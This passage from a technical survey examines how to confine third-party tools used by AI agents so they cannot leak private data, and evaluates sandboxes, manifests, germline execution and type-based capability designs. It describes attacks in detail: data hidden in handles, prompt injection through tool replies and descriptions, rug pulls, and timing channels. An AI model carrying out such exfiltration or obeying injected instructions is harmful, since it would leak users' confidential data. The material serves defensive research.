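Suppose that Tax has to fetch the current tables from the tax firm's server. The usual safeguard is an egress allowlist that permits connections only to that server. But the tax firm owns Tax, so Tax can still send the salaries to its owner, which is the leak Lampson was worried about.

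For a simple lookup, the company can satisfy Lampson's masking rule by having the host download the complete tables and pass them to Tax as an input. Tax then needs no network access, and the company can confine it as in the previous case.

This does not work if the outside service needs private data. Aun and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends scanned documents to a service that converts them to text. The service may see the company's invoices but not its salary sheet. The tool receives the salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later call, and hidden code adds the salary sheet to the invoice request. The request goes to an allowed destination, and the agent gets the correct text back.

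Starting a fresh copy of the tool for every call prevents this leak, since the new copy has never received the salary sheet. A fresh copy does not help if one call legitimately supplies both documents, for example so that the tool can refer to the salary sheet while annotating the invoice.

Aun and colleagues propose a method called germline execution for both situations. For each call, the system makes new copies of the tool from a clean process that has never held user data. One copy receives only the invoice, and a trusted broker sends only this copy's request to the text service. Another copy receives both documents and replies to the agent. Germline execution builds on secure multi-execution and, like that method, does not depend on what the code does, because the copy that writes the outgoing request never receives the salaries.

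The system has to use the destinations that the tool declared in advance to decide which copies to make. If it made a copy only when the tool tried to contact a service, the copy that holds the salaries could control whether the service receives a request. That would leak one bit per call, much as a service in Lampson's scheme could leak one by accepting or rejecting an order. The method still leaves timing channels open.

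#### A remote server

If Tax runs on the tax firm's machine, the firm receives the salaries as soon as the host sends them, so confining Tax can't keep them from the firm. The company can control only what it sends. It could replace the names with numbers and restore the names when the table comes back. The tax firm would still learn 40 salaries, but not whose they were.

Under Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not see the whole conversation. The host has to enforce this, but the tool's publisher writes the list of inputs it requests. A server may also ask for more information before it completes a call. The specification recommends showing the user what a tool is about to receive, to prevent deliberate or accidental leaks. That helps only if the user knows what the calculation needs, and a clerk, for example, might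 not question a request for dates of birth.

### The model as a relay

Lampson's definition lets a confined program send information to its caller. This was safe in his setting because the caller acted for the customer and already had the data. If the caller is a payroll program, for example, it is a fixed program that prints the table it receives, and nothing in the table can make it send the salaries elsewhere.

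A language model is less predictable because its next action depends on everything it has read, including replies from tools. It may also have other tools that reach the outside world. This breaks the assumption that information returned to the caller stays with the customer. Lampson's transitivity rule does not help, because it covers the programs that a confined program calls, not its caller.

The reply can carry the data itself. Suppose the tax firm offers a local, fully confined tool that prepares a filing and a remote tool that submits it. The local tool returns a reference number, which the model passes to the remote tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) encourages a similar pattern within a single server. The protocol has no sessions, so a server that must link a call to earlier work returns a string called a handle, and the model supplies it again in later calls. The protocol's announcement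 presents the model's ability to "thread it between tools" as an advantage.

The specification recommends handles that reveal nothing about their structure, and suggests a random identifier, such as a UUIDv4, for servers that do not check who is calling. A UUIDv4 has 122 random bits, enough to encode seven salaries at 17 bits each, so six filings could carry all 40 salaries to the tax firm. The model would have done nothing unusual, and a clerk asked to approve each call would see only a seemingly meaningless string.

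The specification also warns that a handle is "a name, not a capability" on servers that check their callers. Such a server must therefore decide on every call whether the caller may use the handle. On a server that doesn't check, anyone who has the string can use the handle, so it works like a capability that is only a secret string of bits.

The reply can also carry instructions. Tax might return the correct table with an instruction to e-mail the salary file to the tax firm for verification. If the model has an e-mail tool and complies, the salaries leave without passing through Tax's sandbox. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text given to the model as data changes what the model does. A tool's description can have the same effect before the model calls the tool, because the host gives the model the description at the start.

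Information can leak even when no tool is malicious. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) list "context bleed", in which information from one server stays in the model's text and accidentally ends up in a request to another server. They also describe attacks that chain harmless tools, such as one that reads files and another that sends e-mail.

In the earlier arrow diagrams, the model has an arrow to every tool, so it connects Tax to all the others. The connectivity rule then gives only a "maybe". The model also becomes part of the trusted computing base, although nobody can predict how it will respond to every possible reply.

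The remedy is to restrict what the caller can do with a reply. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a fixed policy govern the flow of data between tools and that agents treat tool outputs as observations, not instructions. Some designs label each reply so that the system can determine where it may be sent.

Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that a single sandbox cannot remove the danger, because one step of an agent's work often needs private data, outside communication and untrusted content at once. They suggest dividing the task into stages. One stage might read private data without network access, while another uses the network and receives only what the first deliberately passes on. This makes the transfer between stages explicit, but someone still has to decide what may be passed on.

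### How near sandboxes come to a factory

A KeyKOS factory limited a program's connections and reported any holes in advance. Current sandboxes provide different parts of this arrangement.

**Linux namespaces and Landlock.** A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system. In a network namespace with no outside connection, Tax cannot reach the internet by any protocol. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, rely on namespaces.

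Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and the programs it starts. According to Wang and Zheng, it covers files, some communication between processes, and connections over TCP, the protocol that most web traffic uses, but not UDP or ICMP. If the host relied on Landlock alone and blocked all TCP connections, Tax could still send the salaries over UDP. Landlock's network rules also specify ports, not destinations, so a rule that permits the usual port for secure web traffic permits connections to every website on that port.

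Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock with a filter on requests to the kernel and a supervisor that checks each destination. It can also limit web requests to particular methods, hosts and paths. Sandlock can apply those limits to encrypted traffic only if the tool inside accepts a certificate from the sandbox, which lets the sandbox read the requests. Even then, a rule that permits Tax to fetch one page does not restrict the rest of the request, so Tax might still hide a salary there.

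These mechanisms resemble Hydra more than KeyKOS because they impose limits on a program without first reporting what connections it would have. The customer must also trust the Linux kernel, which is unverified and far larger than seL4. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel faults and side channels from the attacks they consider.

Capsicum is a capability system in FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A process that enters its capability mode can no longer open files by name or make new connections by address. It can use only the files and connections it already has open or receives from another program, and each carries its own set of rights. This resembles the earlier example where the shell gives `cat` two open files. But a program often enters this mode itself, after opening whatever its author chose. To get the benefit of a factory, the company would need a trusted launcher that chose Tax's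 initial connections and showed the company the list.

**WebAssembly components.** WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that can reach the outside world only through functions that its runtime supplies. A component is a WebAssembly program that lists, in a standard form, every function it needs from outside. A trusted runtime can read this list before starting the program. The publisher cannot hide a connection by leaving it off the list, because the program cannot call an outside function that is not listed. Of the mechanisms here that apply to third-party tools, this is the closest equivalent to a factory's list of holes.

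Microsoft's Wassette runs such components as MCP tools and blocks them from files, network hosts and environment variables until someone grants access. These grants are necessary because the component's own list is fairly general. The list may show that Tax can make web requests, but not which server it will contact.

The list is also complete only if programs cannot bypass the runtime. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system with 18 such functions for agents, and its kernel checks every one that can have side effects. The author withdrew an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths to side effects, because six paths outside the WebAssembly runtime were still unchecked.

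**Permission manifests.** A manifest is a file that lists what a tool may use, such as particular folders, network hosts or passwords. Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound, modeled on Android's app permissions, combines a manifest with a sandbox that enforces it. AgentBound works with existing tool servers, whereas developers would have to compile their servers for WebAssembly to use that approach. Bühler and colleagues can also generate manifests from a server's source code, though the developers who reviewed these manifests found some needed corrections.

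Enforcement makes a false manifest much less useful to a dishonest publisher. If the tax firm leaves its server off the list, Tax can't connect to it, but if the firm lists more than Tax needs, the customer has to notice. MCP's annotations, in which a publisher describes how a tool behaves, are not enforced this way, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

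*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) goes further for programs that an agent writes itself. Each program has a compiler-checked type that lists every permission it requests, so a person can see what the program may do without reading its code. L3M also proves that a new agent never starts with permissions that exceed its parent's. To limit the relay problem, once a step in a container has access to private source code, the system denies network access to that step and all later steps of the same plan. These guarantees hold only for programs written in the language Lean, so they do not extend to a tax firm's existing tool.

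### Whether a sandbox is enough

To argue for sandboxes, Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious server that supposedly looks up places on Google Maps. Its code instead assembles another address from a list of numbers and contacts that. A reviewer could easily miss this, but a sandbox that allows only Google's address blocks the connection even if nobody understands the code. Lampson wanted this advantage from confinement, and it applies to any tool that would have to contact a forbidden address to send data to its publisher.

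Aun and colleagues object that this kind of sandbox controls where data may go but not which data is sent. They regard their leak through the text service as a limit of the approach rather than a mistake in any particular sandbox. Bühler and colleagues accept that access control cannot stop misuse of the permissions it grants.

The same limit applied to permitted holes in KeyKOS. An allowlist is therefore enough to keep the data confidential if the list is empty or if every destination on it is allowed to see everything the tool can obtain. The local Tax with built-in tables meets this condition, but the text service does not as long as the tool that calls it can also obtain the salary sheet.

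Even an empty allowlist blocks only what the tool sends directly. Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that manipulate the model without making a server access system resources, so their sandbox isn't meant to prevent a reply that hides salaries in a reference number.

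## Controlled attacks on confined tool servers

Researchers test sandboxes for tool servers by running malicious tools inside them and recording what gets out. Such a test needs two controls. The attack must succeed with the sandbox off, since otherwise its failure inside the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox stopped it. An ordinary request must also succeed with the sandbox on, because a sandbox that blocked everything would stop the attack too.

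In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied both controls to servers that were vulnerable but not malicious. One server, for example, has a tool that adds files to the next set of changes in a code repository and another that displays those changes. The first tool did not check that a file belonged to the repository, so a misled agent could add a file of passwords from elsewhere on the machine and then display it.

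For each suspected flaw, Huang and colleagues used a language model to help work out which folders the tool needed, and limited a sandbox to those. They ran the attack without the sandbox, then ran an ordinary request and then the attack inside it. They confirmed 150 cases in which the sandbox stopped a working attack and the ordinary request still succeeded. Because a case counted only if the sandbox stopped the attack, these cases don't measure how often sandboxing works, but they show that a policy can be strict enough to prevent these reads and still leave the tool usable.

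### AgentBound: a manifest for each server

AgentBound uses 18 permissions, such as reading files, running commands, making outgoing connections and reading the clipboard. Bühler and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, although they are entries in a file rather than references that a program holds. To choose them, the researchers collected 16 uses of AI agents from the literature and matched each with Android's permissions. They removed or merged permissions that did not suit desktop computers, and added a few for features such as environment variables, which often hold passwords.

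A manifest for Tax might list reading files and making outgoing connections. When the agent first starts Tax, the user narrows these general permissions to specific ones, such as read-only access to one folder and connections to one address. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run. The manifest resembles a factory's list of holes, and the user's choices resemble the reference factory that a KeyKOS customer builds.

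AgentBound's manifest generator uses one language model to draft five manifests from a server's code and documentation, and another to check them against the code and merge them. Bühler and colleagues used it to generate manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers. The developers who replied said the vocabulary covered everything their servers needed, and they judged 80.9 percent of the manifests correct without changes.

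The 80.9 percent figure does not distinguish between two kinds of error with different consequences. If a manifest omits a permission the tool needs, the tool fails and somebody notices. Granting network access that the tool does not need causes no such failure, but it allows data to leak.

AgentBound enforces a manifest by running each server in its own container, with access to only the permitted folders and a firewall that blocks all but the permitted addresses. The container downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts network access. If the package can run its own code during installation and the company's folders are already available, it could send their data out. The firewall also filters by IP address, which many websites can share, so permitting one website may permit others at the same address.

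Bühler and colleagues tested the sandbox with several malicious servers, some of which they wrote themselves. They considered attacks including prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions. In a "puppet attack", one server's description changes how the agent uses another server. In a "rug pull", a server behaves well at first and changes its description later, for instance after the third call.

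AgentBound blocked most of the threats. The researchers give an example of how it can stop some attacks that work through the model. A poisoned description contains instructions to overwrite every file the model reads and send the contents to a stranger's website. The model may follow them, but both actions fail because the file server has read-only access to the code and the web server can connect only to a documentation site. AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to the running time.

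### MCPGuard-Dynamic: policies in the kernel

Meta released MCPGuard-Dynamic as open-source code in May 2026. It enforces policies on files, programs and network destinations using eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel. MCPGuard's four eBPF programs run checks when a process opens a file, connects to the network or starts a program. They also track new processes, presumably so that a tool cannot escape its policy by starting another process.

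Such programs take effect as soon as they are attached to the kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a different tool, which loads its list of target processes before attaching a policy because the policy would otherwise briefly apply to every process on the machine.

Aun and colleagues tested MCPGuard against their own design, germline execution. They wrote strict policies for a session of six calls. In the session, an agent summarizes personnel and board documents, sends an invoice to an outside service that converts scanned documents to text, and publishes a summary of a press release. The outside service may receive financial documents but not personnel or board documents.

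The MCPGuard evaluation covered one honest release and four malicious ones, each run three times under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations, for a total of 105 runs. Four of the seven configurations use the eBPF programs.

| Release | Without eBPF | With eBPF |
|---|---|---|
| Connects to an unlisted host | Leaks in every run | No leak |
| Adds documents from earlier calls to the invoice request | Leaks in every run | Leaks in every run |
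| Adds other files it may read to the invoice request | Leaks in every run | Leaks in every run |
| Hides earlier data in its reply to the agent | Inactive | Inactive |
| Honest release | No leak | No leak |

The release that hides data in its reply sent nothing even without enforcement, so its failure can't be used to evaluate MCPGuard. The other results show that the kernel programs blocked the unlisted host, as they were built to do. One configuration reapplies the policy before each call, but the tool's process keeps running between calls and retains whatever it has stored in memory.

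### Invocation purity

An allowlist protects individual documents only if the tool has what Aun and colleagues call invocation purity, meaning that whatever a call sends to a destination depends only on data that the destination may see. A tool can violate this in the two ways described earlier, by keeping the salary sheet from a previous call or by mixing it with the invoice within one call. The publisher's signature is valid in both cases, because it shows who published the code, not what the code does.

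Some defenses label each tool reply to control where the agent may send it. Two of these defenses, CaMeL and FIDES, base the label mainly on the tool and the inputs of the current call. If Tax receives the salaries in one call and repeats them in its reply to the next call, whose only input is public, that reply may be labeled public.

### Germline execution

Germline execution gives each copy of a tool only the data that its destination may see. To decide what this is, the company gives each document a set of labels and each destination a set of labels it is cleared for. Document *x* may go to destination *d* if

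labels(*x*) ⊆ clearance(*d*)

Suppose that the invoice has the label "finance" and the salary sheet has the label "HR". The text service is cleared for finance, and the agent for both. The agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice, with the salary sheet as a reference. The call then proceeds as follows:

1. *Start from a clean process.* When the host installed the tool, it checked the publisher's signature and started the code in a confined process called the germline, which never receives user data. The name comes from a theory in biology that what body cells acquire does not pass to the cells from which offspring develop.
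2. *Group the recipients.* The system groups the tool's declared destinations and the agent by which documents each may see. It reads the labels but not the documents. The text service may see one document and the agent two, so the system needs two copies of the tool.
3. *Check the germline.* Before making each copy, a trusted program called the broker checks that the germline has only one thread, no unexpected open files or connections, and no writable memory that it shares with other processes. If a check fails, the broker refuses to run the tool.
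4. *Run the copy for the text service.* This copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet. The broker sends its request to the text service, records the request and the reply, and gives the copy the reply. It then discards the copy's result and ends the copy.
5. *Run the copy for the agent.* This copy receives both documents. The broker does not send its request to the text service, but compares it with the recorded one. If the two match, the copy receives the recorded reply. If they differ, it receives a placeholder. Its result goes to the agent with the labels of everything the copy received, and the broker ends it.

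If hidden code tries to add the salary sheet to the request, the copy for the text service has no sheet to add, and the other copy's altered request never leaves the machine.

Sometimes two destinations are allowed to receive the same documents but have different clearances. The system then makes a separate copy for each, because a reply from one might contain data that the other is not allowed to receive.

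Some tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login token or a cache. The broker stores this data outside the copies, in a separate slot for each clearance, and records the labels of any data it may derive from. In a test, a tool stored an HR document during one call and returned it during another that had only public inputs. The reply carried the HR label, so a policy check blocked its publication. With the labeling of stored data turned off, the check allowed it.

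### Compared with memorylessness and the factory

Each copy is memoryless in Lampson's sense, since it ends with the call and keeps no data for the next one. The tool can still keep data between calls because the broker stores it. KeyKOS also let programs keep data, but relied on each instance belonging to one customer. This confines the data only if the instance has no outside connection. Once the customer permits a hole, any data the instance has stored can leak through it.

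The germline resembles a KeyKOS factory because it creates new instances from code that has never held the customer's data, and the tool's declared destinations correspond to the factory's list of holes. A KeyKOS customer could also order a new instance for every call so that no data carried over between calls. But an instance with a permitted hole could still mix the two documents in a single call, so a cautious customer would have to reject the tool. Germline execution lets the customer use such a tool by separating the data that each hole can carry.

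This depends on the publisher declaring the tool's destinations, but a dishonest publisher gains nothing by declaring them falsely. The broker blocks requests to undeclared hosts, and the company decides what each declared host may see. Declaring extra hosts can only slow the call, since it requires more copies.

### What the theorem covers

Aun and colleagues prove a property they call sink noninterference, which is noninterference with each outside destination as the observer. In simplified form, for any tool and any declared destination *d*:

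requests to *d* = *F*(metadata, documents *d* may see, state *d* may see, clock and random seed, permitted replies)

The function *F* depends on the tool's code, which may be malicious. The contents of the salary sheet are not among the inputs for the text service, so changing a salary cannot change what the text service receives.

Only one copy can reach the text service. Its starting memory contains no user data, and the broker gives it only the inputs listed above. A program's output depends only on its starting memory and its inputs, so a request to the service can depend on nothing else. Induction over the calls extends this proof to a whole session.

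The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- A copy can communicate only through the broker, and timing does not count as communication.
- The germline contains no user data.
- The Linux kernel, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are all correct.
- The name of the function, its arguments, and the names and labels of the documents are public.
- A reply from a destination may contain anything that destination is cleared to see, so the system labels it accordingly.

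The assumption about arguments is hard to meet for AI agents, because a language model writes the arguments. If the model includes a salary, or the earlier reference number that secretly encodes salaries, every copy receives it and may send it out. The experiments avoided this by using only paths and flags as arguments. The labels on a tool's reply can help another program stop the model from passing the data on, but germline execution alone does not stop it.

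Excluding timing also leaves a channel open. Aun and colleagues measured 37.9 to 47.7 bits a second between copies that ran at the same time. Running the copies one after another reduced this to at most 0.61 bits a second. Leaking the company's 40 salaries, at 17 bits each, would then take about 19 minutes instead of less than 20 seconds.

The researchers also measured the one-bit leak that arises if the system makes copies only when the tool tries to contact a service. Their test tool contacted the text service only when the next bit of a secret was 1. The service recovered all 64 bits in 64 calls when the system created the text service's copy on demand, but obtained no information about the secret when the system created copies from the declared destinations.

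### The attack runs

For the main experiment, Aun and colleagues built five tool servers, for documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail. They wrote 52 updates with hidden code, all of which still did the advertised job. These made 51 attack cases, because two of the updates worked as a pair. Each protected document contained a random marker, and a separate program searched everything that reached the test destinations for markers, including several encoded forms. They ran each case three times under six arrangements:

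| Arrangement | Attack runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline, but one copy receives all the documents | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

The signature stopped almost no attacks, as expected, because the malicious publisher signed the code. Limits on files and destinations stopped every attack that contacted an unlisted host directly. Starting a new process for each call removed most leaks that relied on memory. In the version of the germline that gave one copy all the documents, nine runs still leaked. The two versions differ only in how they divide the documents, so this comparison is good evidence that the division matters.

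All the counts for individual attacks are multiples of three, so the three runs of each case probably gave the same result. The experiment is therefore closer to 51 observations than 153, and the rule of thumb for zero failures would put the upper limit near 6 percent instead of 2 percent. That rule also assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose the cases themselves. The theorem is a better reason than the runs to expect that other code will also fail. The runs test whether the prototype behaves as the theorem assumes.

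The researchers also had a language model write malicious variants of a note-reading tool. Its 189 attempts produced 91 variants that did the advertised job and leaked data when nothing stopped them. An allowlist blocked all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. With Germline execution, the researchers detected no leaks from any of the 91.

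These results describe the two kinds of attack clearly, but the allowlist's overall success rate of 78 percent means little. It depends on how many variants of each kind the researchers produced, and nobody knows how common each kind is among real malicious tools. A publisher who knew that customers used allowlists would presumably choose a permitted host.

The direct comparison with MCPGuard is smaller. When both systems ran the same session, the release that kept earlier documents leaked in all three runs under MCPGuard and in none under germline execution. Aun and colleagues exclude their own version of the release that adds other permitted files, because it sent nothing in that session even without a defense.

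In another experiment, a language model chose the tool calls for seven document tasks and completed all of them. The researchers detected no leak under germline execution. Under the three other arrangements they tried, the release that kept earlier documents leaked two markers in each repetition.

### Evidence of an attempted leak

The victim of a leak usually sees no sign of it, but the broker can sometimes reveal one if a copy with the salary sheet makes a different request from the copy without it. To find the cause, the system reruns the tool with the text service's own state and replies but adds the salary sheet. It also repeats the original run as a control. If the request changes whenever the salary sheet is present and stays the same in the control, it depends on the salary sheet.

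The broker recorded such differences in 12 of the attack runs, from four releases. Repeated runs confirmed that three of the releases used documents the destination could not access. The fourth differed only because of its stored state. Most attacks left no evidence because the call needed only one copy, or because no copy held anything extra to send.

Inspecting the code was less reliable. Once the researchers disguised the hidden code, an automated scan flagged only one of the 52 malicious releases. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed some that waited for a later call or a particular document.

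### Cost and remaining limits

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. The copies run in sequence, so a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. Of the 33 calls in the honest session, 31 needed only one copy. A task run by a language model took a median of 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other arrangements. This overhead is much higher than AgentBound's 0.6 milliseconds but small compared with the time the model takes.

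Aun and colleagues also called four official MCP servers 780 times without changing their code. The results matched those of the unprotected servers, except for a clock value. Servers that keep information in their own memory would need changes, because each copy starts without it. A company has to label its documents and decide what each destination may see. If somebody labels the salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the tool can send it to the text service without violating the theorem.

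The work is a preprint, and the researchers plan to release their code and data only with a later conference version. They designed the defense, the attacks and the test for leaks, so they may have missed the same possibility in all three. The marker test could also miss a leak in an encoding it does not decode. The proof covers every encoding, but it was done on paper and is about a model. The prototype's core is about a thousand lines of Python that run on an unverified Linux kernel, and only tests check that the code matches the model. The seL4 researchers established this kind of match with a machine-checked proof.

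Much of the design does not apply to remote servers, because the host cannot copy a program on somebody else's machine. The broker can restrict what it sends to such a server, and it treats each reply as if it may contain anything the server was ever cleared to receive. In a test with a malicious remote tool, this prevented two markers from reaching a public site. It also blocked all three public posts that an honest remote tool tried to make, while labels based on each call alone blocked one.

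## Tests of confining the agent's own code and data

Even if Tax runs in a perfect sandbox, the agent's model can relay Tax's reply to a tool that has network access. Data may also leak without another tool, because many agents use a model that runs on its provider's computers. When such an agent reads the salary file, it also sends the salaries to that provider. A sandbox around the agent would have to allow both the file read and the connection to the model.

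Researchers have tried two ways of controlling data inside the agent. In TACIT and LACUNA, the model writes its actions as a program, and a compiler checks the program before it runs. CaMeL and FIDES attach labels to data and check the labels at each tool call.

### Capabilities recorded in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The model writes short programs in Scala 3, and the agent sends them to TACIT through MCP. TACIT runs a program only if the compiler accepts it.

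A capability in TACIT is an ordinary value, such as a file handle, that permits some effect. Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns no useful result. A function with no capabilities, such as one of type `String -> String`, is pure. It can compute a result but cannot write to a file, contact the network or print.

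TACIT puts sensitive data in a container called `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` operation. This function must be pure, and its result goes into a new container.

Suppose the salary file is in a classified folder, and `withholding` is a pure function that computes the tax table. The compiler accepts this snippet:

```scala
val salaries = readClassified("secret/salaries.csv")
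val table = salaries.map(text => withholding(text))
println(table)
```

The function passed to `map` uses only its input and `withholding`, so it is pure. The last line prints the table on the clerk's terminal but sends the model only the text `Classified(****)`. The model can use `table` in later snippets without reading it.

Now suppose the program also has a capability for `outbox`, a file that Collector can read. The compiler rejects this line:

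```scala
salaries.map(text => outbox.write(text))
```

The function has the type `String ->{outbox} Unit`, but `map` requires a function with no capabilities. The compiler reports the mismatch, so none of the snippet runs, and the model can try again. In the researchers' tests, an agent wrote nearly the same line to copy classified security recommendations into a file.

The container also addresses the relay problem. The model never reads instructions that Tax hides in its table. If Tax hides salaries in a reference number, the number stays in its container, so the model cannot pass it to a remote filing tool. When a task requires a model to read classified text, the program can send the text to a separate, trusted model on the company's own machine. That model's answer is also classified.

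### What the guarantee depends on

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language:

- *Capability safety.* A program cannot forge a capability or conceal that it uses one. TACIT compiles the model's code in a "safe mode" that bans features such as unchecked type casts, which could make the compiler lose track of a capability.
- *Capability completeness.* Every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, except for effects that the system contains while the program runs.
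- *Local purity.* Types can state that a particular computation uses only certain capabilities, or none.

A KeyKOS factory checked the connections of a whole program, while local purity applies to individual functions. A program can therefore use the network even though its function that handles the salaries has no access to it.

The company must trust the compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library of capabilities and the local model. It doesn't have to trust the cloud model, which an attacker may control, or anything that model reads or writes. The evidence for TACIT is weaker than for seL4. The core of its type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for safe mode itself is still missing.

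TACIT also does not confine an ordinary third-party program. The compiler could check `withholding` in safe mode if the tax firm supplied it as Scala source. But if the firm supplied a finished program, the agent's code could not start it inside `map`, because starting it would require a capability. Someone could write a wrapper and declare it safe, but they would be vouching for Tax, which would still need its own sandbox.

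### Tests of TACIT

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests that asked for secrets directly or under a pretext, such as an emergency password change. Two models attempted all 131 trials with the secrets in `Classified` containers and again with the secrets as plain text.

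| Model | Trials without a leak, classified | Trials without a leak, plain text | Tasks completed, classified | Tasks completed, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The plain-text runs are the control for the attacks, and only 13 of the 262 leaked a secret, 2 with Sonnet and 11 with MiniMax. The other 249 did not leak even without protection, so they give little evidence that the types stopped anything. None of the 120 injections worked on Sonnet in either mode. As with germline execution, the argument for the design is stronger evidence than the runs.

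Sonnet often ran out of time or turns in the plain-text runs, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The completion figures therefore do not show that classification makes agents better at their work.

The researchers separately measured how writing Scala affected the models' performance. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, MiniMax solved 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent with ordinary tool calls. Between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of the τ²-bench code snippets needed another attempt. These results suggest that models can write the required code without much loss in performance, at least when someone has already written a Scala interface for each tool.

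### Capabilities that expire

A program that receives a capability for one step may keep it and use it later. TACIT prevents this by granting capabilities only within a block of code. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to code that a model writes while the surrounding program is already running. The compiler checks the new code as if a programmer had typed it at that point, so the code can use only the capabilities available there.

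In one of their examples, a block provides a capability `io` for reading files. The compiler accepts code that reads a file inside the block and returns the text, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because that function would have the type `String ->{io} String` and carry `io` out of the block. Since the block can still return the text, this rule alone would not protect the salaries, which would also need to be in a `Classified` container.

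LACUNA also makes `map` more flexible. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for processing the salaries without seeing them. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which reads the salaries and writes further code, and the compiler requires the new code to be pure too.

LACUNA reduced task completion more than TACIT did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, compared with 90.0 percent for ordinary tool calls, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89 percent of its code rejected in one group of tasks.

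Capabilities can also expire without a special language. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which gives a coding agent temporary handles for a subtask and withdraws them when, for example, the relevant tests pass. In a controlled comparison, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to use a handle after its subtask had ended, while a version that never withdrew handles allowed all 10. Withdrawing a handle does not erase what the model has already read.

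### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from the untrusted text.

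The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. These tags are called capabilities, although they describe data and do not grant access. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. If Tax's reply contains an instruction to e-mail the salaries, that instruction never reaches the planning model. If the plan already includes an e-mail, the policy can still stop the salaries from going to the wrong person.

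FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, lets its planning model see tool results but tracks what it has seen. Each piece of data has one label for its permitted readers and another for whether it is trusted. Data that combines two sources may go only to people allowed to read both:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

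If only the clerk and the manager may read the salaries, and anyone may read the withholding tables, then only the clerk and the manager may read data that combines the two. The combined data counts as untrusted if either source is untrusted.

FIDES cannot trace which parts of a conversation influenced a model's answer, so the answer inherits the labels of everything the model has read. One untrusted e-mail could therefore block many later actions. To avoid this, FIDES can store untrusted data in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model can then answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an e-mail requests a meeting. The label records that the answer is only yes or no, and a policy may accept it because a single bit is unlikely to carry an effective injection.

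Two rules determine whether a tool call may proceed. An action with consequences must not depend on untrusted data, and every recipient of information must be allowed to read it. Policies can apply either rule or both, and can exempt particular arguments, such as the text of a message.

These rules restrict the data in each call but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. If an agent e-mails the manager only when somebody earns more than $100,000, even a blank e-mail reveals something about the salaries. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy, because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. TACIT's model cannot directly decide whether to send such an e-mail, because `map` protects even a yes-or-no answer about the salaries by keeping it in a container.

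### Security and completed tasks

All four designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the number of successful attacks. Odersky et al. and Zhao et al. took CaMeL's figures from its original paper.

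| Model and design | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 53.8% | 1.4% | 52.8% | 48.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 50.5% | 64.3% | 56.9% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 56.3% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 42.9% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 81.4% | 74.3% | 62.5% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 52.9% | 68.6% | 59.0% | 47.6% | 1 |
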